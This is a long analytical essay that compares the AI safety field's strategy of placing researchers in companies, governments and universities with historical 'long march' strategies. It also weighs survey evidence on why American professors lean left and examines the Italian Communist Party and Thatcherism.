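Governments cannot match AI companies' pay, and 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason a good candidate might make more difference in government. The best-known programme in the United States is the Horizon Fellowship, which the Horizon Institute for Public Service launched in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It prepares people who know about AI or biotechnology for policy work and supports them for up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A congressional office that could not otherwise afford an AI specialist gets one for little or nothing, and the fellow learns how staff draft a bill. Critics soon complained that this gave a wealthy donor influence over lawmaking, and a wider backlash in Washington followed.

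Jason Matheny's career shows how a well-connected person can move between these institutions. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, and in 2022 he became head of the RAND Corporation, one of the government's oldest sources of outside policy research.

The British government went further and sought out such people itself. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. To chair it, the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay calling on the companies to slow down. By Hogarth's account, his department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI when he arrived. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and its main job was to test the companies' most capable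 models for dangerous abilities. It had more than thirty technical staff by May 2024 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Many of them came from the companies or from the field's own programmes. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to direct research at the institute. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. 80,000 Hours cites her as an example in *What should you do next?*, which urges people at AI companies to use influence that "may disappear soon". Joseph Bloom, who leads the institute's work on understanding what happens inside models, is a former MATS fellow. In Washington, Paul Christiano took a similar route. He left OpenAI, founded a research non-profit, and then took a senior safety post at the institute's US government counterpart.

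This movement gives governments expertise they could hardly have built alone. It also means that the people testing a model may be former colleagues of those who made it. Transformer found that those involved generally handled such conflicts in good faith, but that the appearance of a conflict remained.

The institute was a success for the strategy, and Transformer credits it with inspiring similar bodies in other countries. But its success depended on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who thought the subject was important and wanted Britain to lead on it. The field had people ready when he asked for them. In the United States, the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required some openness about powerful models, but the Trump administration revoked it.

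### Universities

The university, where Dutschke's march began, has become the least important of the three routes in AI safety, and much of the field developed outside it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended university, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his online essays drew in many later researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought some of the same concerns to Oxford. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

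Funders also supported doctoral students, whom they could reach before companies did. Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, later started another. But most academics long regarded AI safety as fringe. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics felt the kind of suspicion people have of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

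Since then, people in the field have become less interested in universities, despite universities' growing interest in AI safety. Academics usually cannot afford to train large models, and the companies keep their best ones closed. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of what a typical member of OpenAI's technical staff earns. Researchers who expect human-level AI in two years may also not want to wait three months for a conference to accept a paper. Oxford was an especially difficult place for the field. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed there in April 2024, and its staff reported that the Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from hiring or raising money since 2020.

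The field responded by building something close to Marcuse's counter-institutions. It has its own research non-profits, training programmes and forum, LessWrong, where researchers can publish an idea and read criticism of it overnight. Unlike the radical newspapers of 1972, these bodies have had enough money to do their work well, but their speed has had drawbacks. Researchers in the established field of natural language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Outsiders also have less reason to trust findings that only members of the same small community have checked.

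Universities still matter for a strategy that can take twenty years to work, like the one Schelsky feared. Most people in AI safety do not think they have that long, and MATS has shortened the equivalent training to a few months.

### The precedents

Open Philanthropy looked for historical examples of what it was trying to do. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which considers how small fields of research or advocacy grew, especially when philanthropists helped. The cases include bioethics, cryonics, neoliberalism and the American conservative legal movement. His main conclusion was that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work.

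The neoliberal example goes back to 1947, when the economist Friedrich Hayek gathered a few dozen free-market thinkers at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland. An American foundation paid for many of the Americans to attend. Hayek thought socialists had won by persuading intellectuals, who then persuaded everyone else, and he advised his side to do the same. The businessman Antony Fisher took this advice and founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. Its ideas reached the government about 24 years later, under Margaret Thatcher.

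Conservative law students at Yale and Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It held debates, introduced young lawyers to judges and officials, and took no official positions. By the 2020s a majority of the Supreme Court had ties to it. Of all the precedents, this is probably the most like AI safety's placement strategy, since law is a small profession in which a few appointments have large effects. But the society's members also belonged to a coalition that could win elections, and they reached the Supreme Court because Republican presidents nominated them and Republican senators voted for them.

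The Fabian Society is an even closer comparison in character. A small group of middle-class socialists founded it in London in 1884 and named it after Fabius Maximus, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by avoiding battle. Throughout the 1890s it had fewer than a thousand members, including the playwright George Bernard Shaw and Sidney Webb, a former Colonial Office clerk. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI safety and effective altruism, reviewed a history of the Society in 2018. The review shows only that people in these circles were curious about the Fabians.

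The Fabians called their method **permeation**. At first they joined the associations of existing parties, mostly the Liberals', rather than founding their own. They supplied politicians with facts, draft resolutions and arguments. Shaw boasted in 1892 that members had "pulled all the wires" they could reach and had given the first London County Council ideas it would never otherwise have had. Webb joined the council that year and helped build up technical education in London. He and his wife Beatrice worked with a Conservative government on the Education Act of 1902.

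It is doubtful how much of this the Fabians caused. Edward Pease, who wrote the history that Alexander reviewed, was the Society's secretary for more than twenty years and had every reason to think well of it. The historian Eric Hobsbawm concluded that the Fabians had greatly exaggerated their influence, especially on the Liberals. By 1893 the Fabians had lost patience with a Liberal government that had done little of what they wanted, and Shaw and Webb called on the trade unions to fund their own candidates for parliament. Webb's most lasting achievement was probably the constitution he helped draft for the Labour Party in 1918, when the unions had already given the party a mass base.

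If the field inherited anything from the left's history through these studies, it came from the Fabians and from free-market thinkers who admired socialist methods. Its strategy resembles Gramsci's and Dutschke's in structure but does not descend from theirs. Yudkowsky and Bostrom started from forecasts about machines. Anyone who accepts those forecasts and sees how few companies are involved could arrive at the placement strategy without having heard of Gramsci's *Prison Notebooks*.

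### Four strategies compared

| | Gramsci | Dutschke | The New Right | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who enters** | Organic intellectuals from the working class, and traditional ones whom the party wins over | Students first, then workers | Writers and academics; for Francis, organisers among Middle Americans | Researchers, engineers and policy specialists |
| **For whom they act** | Workers, allied with peasants | A majority that has yet to become conscious | A people or nation | Humanity as a whole, often including future generations |
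| **What binds them** | A disciplined mass party | Small groups and shared risk | Journals, clubs and friendships | Funders, fellowships, forums and friendships |
| **What follows once they win positions** | They take power and found a new state | They transform the institutions and finally leave them behind | Parties that share their outlook govern | They add tests, safeguards and rules, and some want to halt development |
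| **Role of the public** | Gives active consent and takes part | Learns through enlightenment and confrontation | Absorbs a new culture, then votes | Mostly watches, though some groups now want a mass movement |
| **Openness about the aim** | Open in principle, coded in prison | Announced on television | Open about the method, careful with vocabulary | Open in career advice, often discreet in Washington |

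AI safety has a much narrower goal than the other three. Most people in the field want to prevent one technology from causing a catastrophe, and they disagree about almost everything else. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, describes the views of likely donors, who include both Republicans and Democrats. Some want the state to take over the AI companies, and others think the companies should be trusted as stewards. Some think the most advanced models should stay inside the companies that build them, while others believe that only gradual public release is safe.

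A narrow goal is easier to achieve. An engineer can add a safeguard without first changing how millions of people think, and a government can create a testing institute in months. But the goal is narrow only while its holders want tests and safeguards. Carlsmith, for example, supports the right kind of global ban on building AI far beyond human ability until people understand much better how to do it safely. To enforce it, governments would have to stop some of the world's richest companies from making what they most want to make, and probably inspect one another's data centres. Well-placed employees could not bring this about just by doing their jobs well.

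The field also has no party and no class behind it. 80,000 Hours can advise an engineer to leave a company, but nobody can instruct her to, and once she starts work she takes orders from her employer. The charity relies on friendship in place of party discipline. It tells readers to keep in close touch with others who worry about AI, and warns them against a life in which everyone they talk to depends on the company's success. Dutschke proposed study groups as much the same remedy. Funders have more power than friends because they can decide which organisations exist, but they have little influence over people whom the companies pay far better.

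In Gramsci's terms, the more serious weakness is that AI safety has no class behind it. The Action Party had the same weakness. A working-class party could at least stop the factories by striking. People in AI safety would reply that they act for everyone alive, which is a larger constituency than any class, but that constituency has not joined the movement, pays it no dues and cannot threaten to strike on its behalf.

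The biggest difference is that AI safety depends on the companies it wants to restrain, whereas Dutschke never expected Springer to fund the counter-university. AI safety researchers often need a company's latest model for their experiments, and those on its staff need its permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected what work researchers were willing to start. When Britain's AI Safety Institute was set up, it had no legal power to demand access to models, so it could test only what companies agreed to show it.

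Much of the field's future money may also come from the labs. Leicht expects many employees who care about safety to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend part of the proceeds on politics. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee explained that the company matches relatively early employees' donations of equity three to one, on up to half of what they hold. The more valuable the company becomes, the more its staff can give to the organisations that want to regulate it. Advocates of the strategy can reasonably call this an opportunity, but it also gives those organisations a stake in the industry's growth.

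Anthropic began in 2021 when a group left OpenAI, partly over safety. At first it looked like a counter-institution. Marcuse had wanted counter-institutions to become competitive, and Anthropic became one of the industry's leading companies within three years. 80,000 Hours still rates the companies differently on safety, but it warns that the commercial pressure they all face to build more powerful systems quickly will make them behave more alike.

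The conservative legal movement, one of AI safety's own precedents, shows the risk of depending on business for money. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles describes conservative law firms of the 1970s that set out to fight government regulation in the courts. Business people sat on their boards and paid their costs, and the firms ended up defending particular companies, even when those companies wanted subsidies or protection from competition. The movement did better after it found foundations willing to fund lawyers who would sometimes annoy business. AI safety already has a similar funder in Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook but was also an early investor in Anthropic. Unlike the lawyers, who needed only money, AI safety researchers also need access to the models.

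## Whether a long march explains the politics of universities

American professors are well to the left of the public. Kimball and Rufo trace this to 1960s radicals who moved into the universities. Their claim is easier to test than most claims about a long march, because researchers began asking professors about their politics before the radicals arrived.

A student who was 22 in 1968 would typically have finished a doctorate in the mid-1970s, won tenure in the early 1980s and retired around 2010. If that generation changed the universities, professors as a group should have started moving left in the 1970s and moved fastest in the 1980s and 1990s, when the former students did much of the hiring. The change should be largest in the humanities and social sciences, where activists mostly went, and small in subjects like chemistry. The shift should also have happened because people inside the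 universities chose others like themselves, rather than because conservatives stopped applying.

### Before and after the sixties generation

The baseline is the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education's 1969 survey. The Harvard Crimson reported that the commission mailed questionnaires to 100,000 teachers at more than 300 colleges and universities, and about 60,000 replied. The political scientist Everett Ladd and the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the results famous. According to the tables in *Faculty Opinion Survey* (1970), 5.5 per cent of respondents called themselves left, 41.5 per cent liberal, 24.9 per cent middle-of-the-road and 24.4 per cent conservative. Other publications put the combined left and liberal share at 45 or 46 per cent, probably because they weighted the replies differently. In the 1968 presidential election, which Richard Nixon narrowly won, 50 per cent of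 respondents had voted for Hubert Humphrey and 30 per cent for Nixon.

The differences between subjects already existed too. Left and liberal professors made up 81 per cent of sociologists, 77 per cent of philosophers and 66 per cent of English teachers, but only 29 per cent of engineers and 18 per cent of those in agriculture. The student radicals of 1968 were still these professors' students. Conservatives had been complaining about liberal professors at least since 1951, when William F. Buckley published *God and Man at Yale*.

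The professors of 1969 may still have let radicals into the universities. When the commission asked them about radical student activism, 44 per cent approved, nearly all with reservations, and in sociology 75 per cent approved. This gives some support to Kimball's complaint about obliging liberals, although 54 per cent of all professors disapproved.

Ladd and Lipset also found that younger professors were more liberal than older ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Rise of Faculty Centrism*. The average should therefore have drifted left as the older ones retired, with or without a march, but for about thirty years it did not. Richard Hamilton and Lowell Hargens compared the Carnegie surveys of 1969, 1975 and 1984 and found a slight overall move to the right. Magness and Waugh (2022), in *The Hyperpoliticization of Higher Ed*, extend the series with surveys by the Higher Education Research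 Institute (HERI) at the University of California, Los Angeles, which has asked professors about their politics roughly every three years since 1989. They put the liberal and far-left share of professors at 44.7 per cent in 1969 and 44.8 per cent in 1998.

Then it rose quickly, to 59.8 per cent in 2016–17. The far-left share rose from 4.2 per cent in 1992 to 11.5 per cent. The shift came after 2000, when the students of 1968 were in their fifties and approaching retirement, rather than in the 1980s, as we would expect if a long march had caused it.

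The rise itself is in dispute. Tyson and Oreskes (2020) trace the debate about liberal bias to a right-wing campaign, begun in the mid-twentieth century, to discredit universities and the press. They object that HERI asks only one question about politics, and prefer a survey by the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons that put the liberal share at about 44 per cent. Magness and Waugh, who work for a libertarian institute, reply correctly that Gross and Simmons did their survey in 2006, before most of the rise. Magness and Waugh's series joins two surveys with different samples, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a rise of fifteen points is hard to attribute to sampling. A harder problem is that political words change their meaning. Magness and Waugh concede that positions once thought radical may no longer be, so although the share of liberals held steady between 1969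 and 1998, what those liberals believed may have changed somewhat.

A defender of the claim could explain the late date by saying that the march worked with a delay, because the radicals trained the students who became professors around 2000. But it would be odd if the radicals' own arrival, followed by twenty years of their votes on appointments, had not changed the totals.

But totals can hide changes within subjects. Klein and Stern (2005), in *Professors and Their Politics*, conclude that the Democrats' dominance among American social scientists grew significantly after 1970. Voter registration gives an idea of where it grew most. In a study published in 2021, Mitchell Langbert and Sean Stevens counted registered Democrats and Republicans among tenured and tenure-track professors at top-ranked universities. The table compares some of their Democrat-to-Republican ratios with the ratio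 of Humphrey to Nixon voters in the Carnegie survey.

| Subject | Humphrey voters per Nixon voter, 1968 | Registered Democrats per Republican, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 5.6 | 42.2 |
| Sociology | 8.7 | 27.0 |
| English | 4.5 | 26.8 |
| Biology | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Economics | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because one counts votes and the other registrations, and because the Carnegie sample included many ordinary colleges, where professors tend to be less liberal than at famous ones. The differences between subjects are still informative. The ratios in anthropology and English rose sharply, as the claim predicts. But the ratio in biology grew about as much as in English, roughly sixfold, and hardly anyone thinks that radicals captured biology. Economics barely moved, although 62 per cent of economists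 were left or liberal in 1969. Samuel Abrams, who analysed HERI's data, found that every discipline moved left between 1989 and 2014 and that the gap between the liberal arts and the hard sciences widened. It seems that some general influence pushed the whole profession to the left, and that other influences, which could include a march, pushed the humanities and some of the social sciences further.

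### The newest surveys

*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published since 2012 and found that liberals outnumbered conservatives in all but one, a survey that Florida's legislature had ordered and that the state's faculty union told its members to ignore. The review was published in February 2026 by Heterodox Academy, an organisation that campaigns for a wider range of views in universities.

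Estimates of the imbalance ranged from two to one to 82 to one, and the more careful studies tended to find a smaller one. The highest ratio came from a 2022 survey of Harvard's arts and sciences faculty by its student newspaper, in which about 1 per cent of respondents called themselves conservative. In the newspaper's 2025 survey, 63 per cent were liberal and 10 per cent conservative, or about six to one. With so few conservatives, a handful more or fewer can change the ratio greatly, and so can a change in who responds.

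Surveys of professors' politics all have low response rates. In a 2025 survey of major research universities, 7 per cent of the professors replied. Of these, 72 per cent were liberal, 19 per cent moderate and 10 per cent conservative, and even in science and engineering 63 per cent leaned left. The Higher Education Research Institute's survey for 2022–23 found 56 per cent liberal or far left, but too few institutions took part for the institute to weight the results. Gross and Simmons followed up people who had not answered their questionnaire and found them slightly more conservative than those who had.

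Voter rolls, unlike surveys, do not depend on who replies. Chin, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Politics of the professoriate*, matched every professor at one state's public universities to the voter rolls every two years from 2014 to 2024. In 2024, 45 per cent of those registered to vote were Democrats and 42 per cent belonged to neither main party. The Democratic share ranged from 29 per cent in computer science to 58 per cent in social work. Over the decade, the overall Democratic share fell by seven percentage points and the Republican share by four.

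Chin and colleagues attribute most of this change to differences between the people who joined the profession and those who left. If professors mainly hired people who shared their politics, newcomers should be at least as Democratic as those they replaced, but here they were less so. However, this is only one state, and elected officials there were attacking tenure. Young professors might have left their party affiliation blank out of caution, or because they thought the Democrats were too moderate.

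### Who wants to be a professor

The main alternative to the long march as an explanation is that liberals are more likely to want to become professors. In *Why are professors liberal?*, Gross and Fosse (2012) tested older explanations using the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. They pooled responses from 1974 to 2008, including those of 326 professors, and calculated how much of the political gap between professors and everyone else would remain if the two groups were alike in other ways.

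Professors were more liberal partly because more of them had advanced degrees and many earned little for people with so much education. They were also more often Jewish, non-religious or from the less conservative Protestant churches, and they were more tolerant of controversial ideas. Inside Higher Ed reports that these four characteristics explained 43 per cent of the gap, which is a lot for such a study but leaves more than half unexplained. Tolerance of controversial ideas also looks rather close to liberalism itself, so it may describe the gap more than explain it.

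To account for the rest, Gross and Fosse proposed that occupations acquire political reputations, much as nursing is seen as work for women. In their account, young liberals, unlike young conservatives, picture themselves as professors, and each new generation of professors confirms the reputation. They said their data could not test this directly. Gross later dated academia's liberal reputation to the Progressive era. According to *Small Fish, Big Pond*, a review of his book in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors, he gave great weight to that association's founding in 1915. Its campaign for academic freedom gave the public the impression that some professors held views that needed protection, and Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s reinforced it.

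On this account, the profession was already liberal when the radicals of the 1960s joined it. They could still have made it more liberal without appointing anyone, since a few famous Marxist professors might put conservative students off graduate school. Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Education, thought the theory fitted literature and sociology better than business or economics. Literature and sociology are also roughly where the registration ratios are most lopsided.

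Critics think the theory excuses universities too easily. The National Association of Scholars' *Why Professors Are Liberal* objects that the research does not address discrimination or the expectation of it. If a conservative student goes to law school because he hears that no sociology department will ever hire him, a survey would count his choice as self-selection, even if what he heard was true. The AAUP review puts conservatives at 18 per cent of graduate students, so much of the gap exists before hiring. Gross and Simmons found that only 9 per cent of professors were conservative, so the share may fall further after graduate school, though the two figures come from different groups and may use different definitions.

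A wider change in the electorate explains the timing better than a march or an old reputation. In *Polarized by Degrees* (2024), the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins describe how Americans with degrees moved towards the Democrats while white voters without degrees moved towards the Republicans. Republicans also came to distrust universities and other bodies that rely on experts. Almost all professors have advanced degrees, so they would have moved towards the Democrats too, including those in biology. That distrust probably also deterred applicants. Chin and colleagues cite a poll in which 83 per cent of Democrats, but only 48 per cent of Republicans, believed that professors act in the public interest.

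Defenders of the long march explanation can answer that graduates moved left because of what they had learned at university. That may be part of the reason, but they would still have to explain why so much of the movement came decades after the radicals arrived. The realignment of graduates, however, does not explain why anthropologists are so much more Democratic than economists, who have spent just as long in education.

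### Tests for discrimination

Gross, Ethan Fosse and Joseph Ma looked for bias at an early point in an academic career by emailing directors of doctoral programmes, posing as prospective students who wanted information. Some of the emails mentioned work for John McCain's or Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, and others did not mention politics. According to UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017), the replies contained no statistically or substantively significant evidence of bias.

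Gross told The Harvard Crimson that the research showed "no direct discrimination against conservatives in the graduate student application process". That claim is too strong, because the experiment did not cover the committee that later ranks the applicants or the one that hires professors. Answering an enquiry takes a director almost no effort, and most programmes like to receive applications. The National Association of Scholars' *A Flawed Experiment* called the idea ingenious but said that it failed in the details. The result does count against the cruder accusation that professors turn conservatives away at first contact.

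Evidence from later in academic careers gives more reason to suspect bias against conservatives. In 2012 Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers asked social and personality psychologists, of whom 6 per cent called themselves conservative, how likely they would be to discriminate against conservative colleagues. Magness and Waugh report that a substantial percentage chose the middle of the seven-point scale, which the survey labelled "somewhat". A 2020 survey of philosophers found that those on the left were slightly less willing than those on the right to hire someone of the opposite view, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But in a department where nearly everyone is on the left, conservatives would suffer most of the harm even if both sides were equally prejudiced.

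These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may do more or less than they say they would. In a 2018 study, James Phillips examined the actual careers of law professors. He found that conservative law graduates who became academics usually ended up at lower-ranked schools than liberals with similar publications. This is the best evidence here that academics select like-minded colleagues, at least in law. It does not show that the radicals of the 1960s started the practice, which could have continued without them in a profession that was already liberal in 1969.

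### What a committed minority can do

Headcounts may also be the wrong measure of a campus's politics. Another essay published by the National Association of Scholars argues that a few vocal and passionate professors influence a campus's climate more than a larger number who only express conservative views in surveys. On this view, a chemist who votes Republican but never mentions it would not offset a colleague who attends every meeting.

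A few committed professors could shift a department's politics through hiring. Suppose three members of a history department of fifteen care about its direction, and the others would rather write their books. The three volunteer for the committee that drafts the next job advertisement, and they advertise for a historian of social movements instead of a historian of diplomacy. This rules out most conservative candidates before anyone has asked about their politics. Partisan Review (1993) made a similar point about promotion, where professors judge their peers and can reinforce an existing outlook without censorship.

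The march thesis fits the origins of some university programmes well. A long student strike at San Francisco State College in 1968–69 led to a school of ethnic studies, and other universities soon founded programmes in Black studies and women's studies. Activists had a large part in designing these programmes and choosing their first teachers. The strike also fits Dutschke's combination of confrontation and entry into institutions better than the quiet infiltration his critics usually describe.

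Norms across the universities changed as well. Magness and Waugh report that in 1989–90, 21 per cent of professors told HERI that their institution gave high priority to helping students learn how to bring about change in American society. By 2016–17 it was 46 per cent. The share who thought it important to encourage students to become "agents of social change" rose from 58 to 81 per cent in the nine years to 2016–17. These shares are far larger than the share of radicals in any survey. About 9 per cent of professors were radical in Gross's data for 2006, as summarised in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Liberal Bias or Neoliberal Bias?* A small group could have made an idea respectable before most of its colleagues adopted it. But "social change" is vague enough for a business professor to endorse, and much of this increase, too, came when the sixties generation was leaving.

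The argument from minorities has the same weakness that Dahrendorf found in Dutschke's theory. If radicals can dominate a university whether they make up 40 per cent of the staff or 4, no survey of the staff can count against the argument. To establish it, a researcher would have to show from job advertisements, reading lists and committee minutes that a department changed after particular people arrived, and that similar departments without them did not. Rufo makes a start by tracing phrases from law reviews into official documents, but he has no comparison group.

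### Whether anyone planned a march in West Germany

Van Hüllen concludes that no organised march through the universities took place in West Germany. The students there had the slogan, so they were the most likely to have carried out a planned march. He has no sympathy for the radicals, whose aims he calls totalitarian, so he has little reason to play down what they did.

When the SDS dissolved itself in March 1970, it declared that the groups which had come out of the revolt now looked to class struggle and organising the proletariat, a plan that meant leaving the university. Van Hüllen found six university lecturers, a publisher, a lawyer and a trade union official among the 21 people in its last leadership circle. Hardly any of the revolt's leading figures reached high political or administrative office.

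Many others did stay in the universities, he says, because the state was expanding higher education very fast in the early 1970s and needed staff. New universities offered well-paid posts for life, and some people became assistant professors without a doctorate. Radicals benefited, as did anyone else of the right age with a degree. The radicals did not act together once inside, and in some faculties rival left-wing groups used the new committee votes to fight each other for years.

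Marburg was an exception. The German Communist Party was well enough organised there to turn parts of the university into something close to a party college, and the appointing bodies chose more like-minded people. Schelsky had warned of this in 1971. It required a disciplined party and favourable voting rules in the same place, and van Hüllen mentions Marburg as one of a few cases.

The next wave was larger, and he estimates that about 80,000 young people passed through communist and similar groups in the 1970s. By the time they graduated, the sixties generation often already held the university posts, so they looked for work in schools, courts and public administration. At the end of the decade many joined the new Green party. They had learned rules of procedure and how to sit through long meetings during their years in small communist parties, and they easily outmanoeuvred the environmentalists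 who had founded the Greens. In 1998 Joschka Fischer, a former street militant, became foreign minister in Gerhard Schröder's government, and three other ministers had been Maoists, Stalinists or Trotskyists.

There are no statistics on how a radical youth affected later careers, so nobody can say how much former radicals changed the offices they entered. Van Hüllen's conclusion is strong evidence against a secret plan, but weaker evidence against Dutschke's own version of the march, which was never meant to have a central command. However, Dutschke's march was supposed to reach the factories, and the former radicals mostly became teachers and civil servants, in a country that was hiring many of both.

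## Whether culture has to be won before the state

Gramsci thought that leadership in civil society had to come before state power. The French New Right agreed with him about this order, though it disagreed with him about most other things. The former radicals in Germany's 1998 government came to power by winning an election, and nobody can say how much the teachers and officials of their generation had helped.

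People who think culture has to be won before the state often claim both that leadership in civil society is necessary for taking and keeping the state and that it is enough. The Italian Communists came close to leading Italy's culture but never governed the country, so they are a good test of whether such leadership is enough. Britain under Margaret Thatcher and Hungary under Viktor Orbán are better tests of whether a party can govern without that leadership.

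### The Italian Communist Party, 1944–1991

Palmiro Togliatti studied with Gramsci in Turin and led the Italian Communist Party (PCI) until his death in 1964. According to Chiarotto (2026), in *O Gramsci de todos*, he made himself the guardian of his friend's papers. In May 1937, two weeks after Gramsci died, he told a colleague not to publish any letters or other unpublished material without his agreement. He later read nearly all the notebooks and reported that parts of them might not be useful to the party in their existing form. The prison letters came out in 1947, a year before the first of the notebooks. Togliatti wanted these writings to be the foundation of a "new party" that would unite workers with intellectuals, peasants and the middle classes.

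The new party had more than two million members by the mid-1950s, and Anderson (2009), in *An Invertebrate Left*, writes that no other party in Europe attracted so many of its country's scholars, writers and artists. He sums up the division of spoils after 1948: "Power fell to the DC; culture to the PCI." The DC were the Christian Democrats, who led every government from 1945 until 1981. Communists also led the largest union federation, and their allies ran co-operatives with about three million members. By February 1976 the party controlled 37 of Italy's 94 provincial capitals, according to *The Italian Communist Party* (1978), a hostile Heritage Foundation report by Samuel Francis, who later urged American conservatives to learn from Gramsci.

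Togliatti's party expected its lead in civil society to eventually bring it state power peacefully. For thirty years, election results seemed to bear this out. The party won 19 per cent of the vote in 1946, 25.3 per cent in 1963 and 27.2 per cent in 1972. Lomellini's *When Hopes Come to Naught* reports that it came within 1.8 points of the Christian Democrats in the 1975 local elections. In June 1976 it took 34.4 per cent of the national vote, against the Christian Democrats' 38.7.

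In 1973, after the overthrow of Salvador Allende in Chile, the Italian Communist leader Enrico Berlinguer argued that the left could not safely govern with a bare majority and proposed a "historic compromise" with the Christian Democrats. Anderson calls the argument specious because Italy was in no danger of civil war. That is a little too confident, since a Fascist veteran had attempted a coup in 1970 and right-wing bombers were still active, but the bargain was certainly a bad one. After the 1976 election the Communists kept a Christian Democrat government in office without getting any ministries. They shared the blame for austerity and harsher police laws, and in 1979 they lost a million and a half votes. When Berlinguer called on Fiat workers to occupy their plants in 1980, few responded. The party fell to 26.6 per cent of the vote in 1987 and dissolved itself in 1991. A former Communist,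 Massimo D'Alema, became prime minister in 1998, leading a coalition that no longer wanted to replace capitalism.

One defence of the theory is that foreign governments kept the Italian Communist Party out of the cabinet. The United States had long opposed Communist ministers in Italy. Some of Jimmy Carter's advisers hinted during his campaign that this might change, but Ciulla (2020), in *The Carter administration and the “communist question” in Italy*, shows that after a year of ambiguity his administration restated its opposition on 12 January 1978. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had already revealed in 1976 that four Western governments had agreed to refuse Italy loans if Communists joined its cabinet. One reason, according to a policy study in the Ford Library, was that the French left would have a better chance of winning if the Italian party governed well.

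The pressure was real, but American officials doubted that it would work well. One US State Department paper predicted that the party would gradually strengthen its role while avoiding provocations that might justify retaliation. Italian voters had also never given the left a majority, so no foreign government had to overrule one. In 1976 the Communists and Socialists together won 44 per cent, though fear of Washington's reaction may have lost them votes.

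Anderson's own explanation is that the party won the wrong part of the culture. It was strong in philosophy, history, literature and film, the subjects that educated Italians had always respected most. It knew little economics or sociology, so it failed to understand either the young southern migrants who rebelled in northern factories in the 1960s or the small export firms that replaced many of those factories in the 1980s. Popular taste belonged first to the Church and then to commercial television, which Silvio Berlusconi came to dominate. Gundle's *Between Hollywood and Moscow* (2000) likewise describes a party that was strong in local government and civil society but struggled with mass communication and consumerism.

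In Gramsci's terms, the party had won over the traditional intellectuals but mostly left others to shape common sense. Common sense did change in the party's favour on one issue. In the 1974 referendum, 59 per cent of voters chose to keep divorce legal, against the wishes of the Church. But Communist leaders had tried to avoid that vote because they feared losing it, so they deserve little credit for the change in attitudes behind the result.

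Anderson also accuses Togliatti of using only half of Gramsci's strategy, keeping the war of position but dropping the war of manoeuvre, even in 1945–46, when the Communists sat in the government and the old regime was at its weakest. Togliatti, as minister of justice, issued an amnesty for Fascists and left the state's officials in place. As late as 1960, 62 of the 64 prefects, who represented the central government in the provinces, had served under Mussolini, as had all 135 police chiefs. The Christian Democrat leader, Alcide De Gasperi, was less patient and expelled the Communists from the government in 1947.

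These explanations count against the party's use of the theory more than against Gramsci. Togliatti invited confusion between the two by calling his strategy specifically "Gramscian". An essay in the New York Review of Books pointed out that this exposed Gramsci's ideas to every criticism of the party's policy. Anderson writes in *The Heirs of Gramsci* that the party used Gramsci to justify whatever its line was at the time. It first treated him as identical with Lenin, then as complementary to Lenin, then as superior to Lenin, and finally discarded him as too Leninist.

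But if, as this defence holds, a party with two million members, the main unions, a third of the voters and most of the famous writers had still not won leadership in civil society, it is hard to say in advance what winning would look like. The theory's supporters then risk recognising hegemony only when somebody takes power.

Central Italy offers a fairer test, because there the party did have the whole of civil society, including co-operatives, clubs, unions and festivals. It governed Bologna without a break from 1945. This success is consistent with the theory, but the record does not show whether local culture or local power came first. The Communists were already winning about 40 per cent of the vote in this "red belt" in 1946, before the notebooks were in print, and socialists had run co-operatives and town halls in the region before Fascism. After 1945 the town halls also helped the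 co-operatives and clubs to grow, so local power and local culture strengthened each other.

### Thatcherism and the missing conversion

British socialists continued to admire the Italian party after its defeat. In *Judging the PCI*, Abse quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who thought the party's strategy the most relevant in Europe for Labour, and Stuart Hall, a founder of British cultural studies, who praised the party for remaining a mass popular force. By then, Hall had concluded that the Conservatives were fighting for hegemony in Britain more effectively than anyone else.

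Stuart Hall anticipated Thatcherism in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), which he wrote with four colleagues. The book studied the panics of the 1970s over youth crime, Black immigration and militant unions. It argued that these fears were creating popular demand for a tougher state, which could govern more harshly while keeping all its democratic forms. Hall called this "authoritarian populism". Thatcher won the general election the next year, and Perry Anderson considers the book's diagnosis the most far-sighted that anyone has made of a society with Gramsci's ideas. In his 1987 essay *Gramsci and Us*, Hall described her project as "regressive modernisation", a drive to remake the economy while appealing to an older Britain of family, nation and self-reliance.

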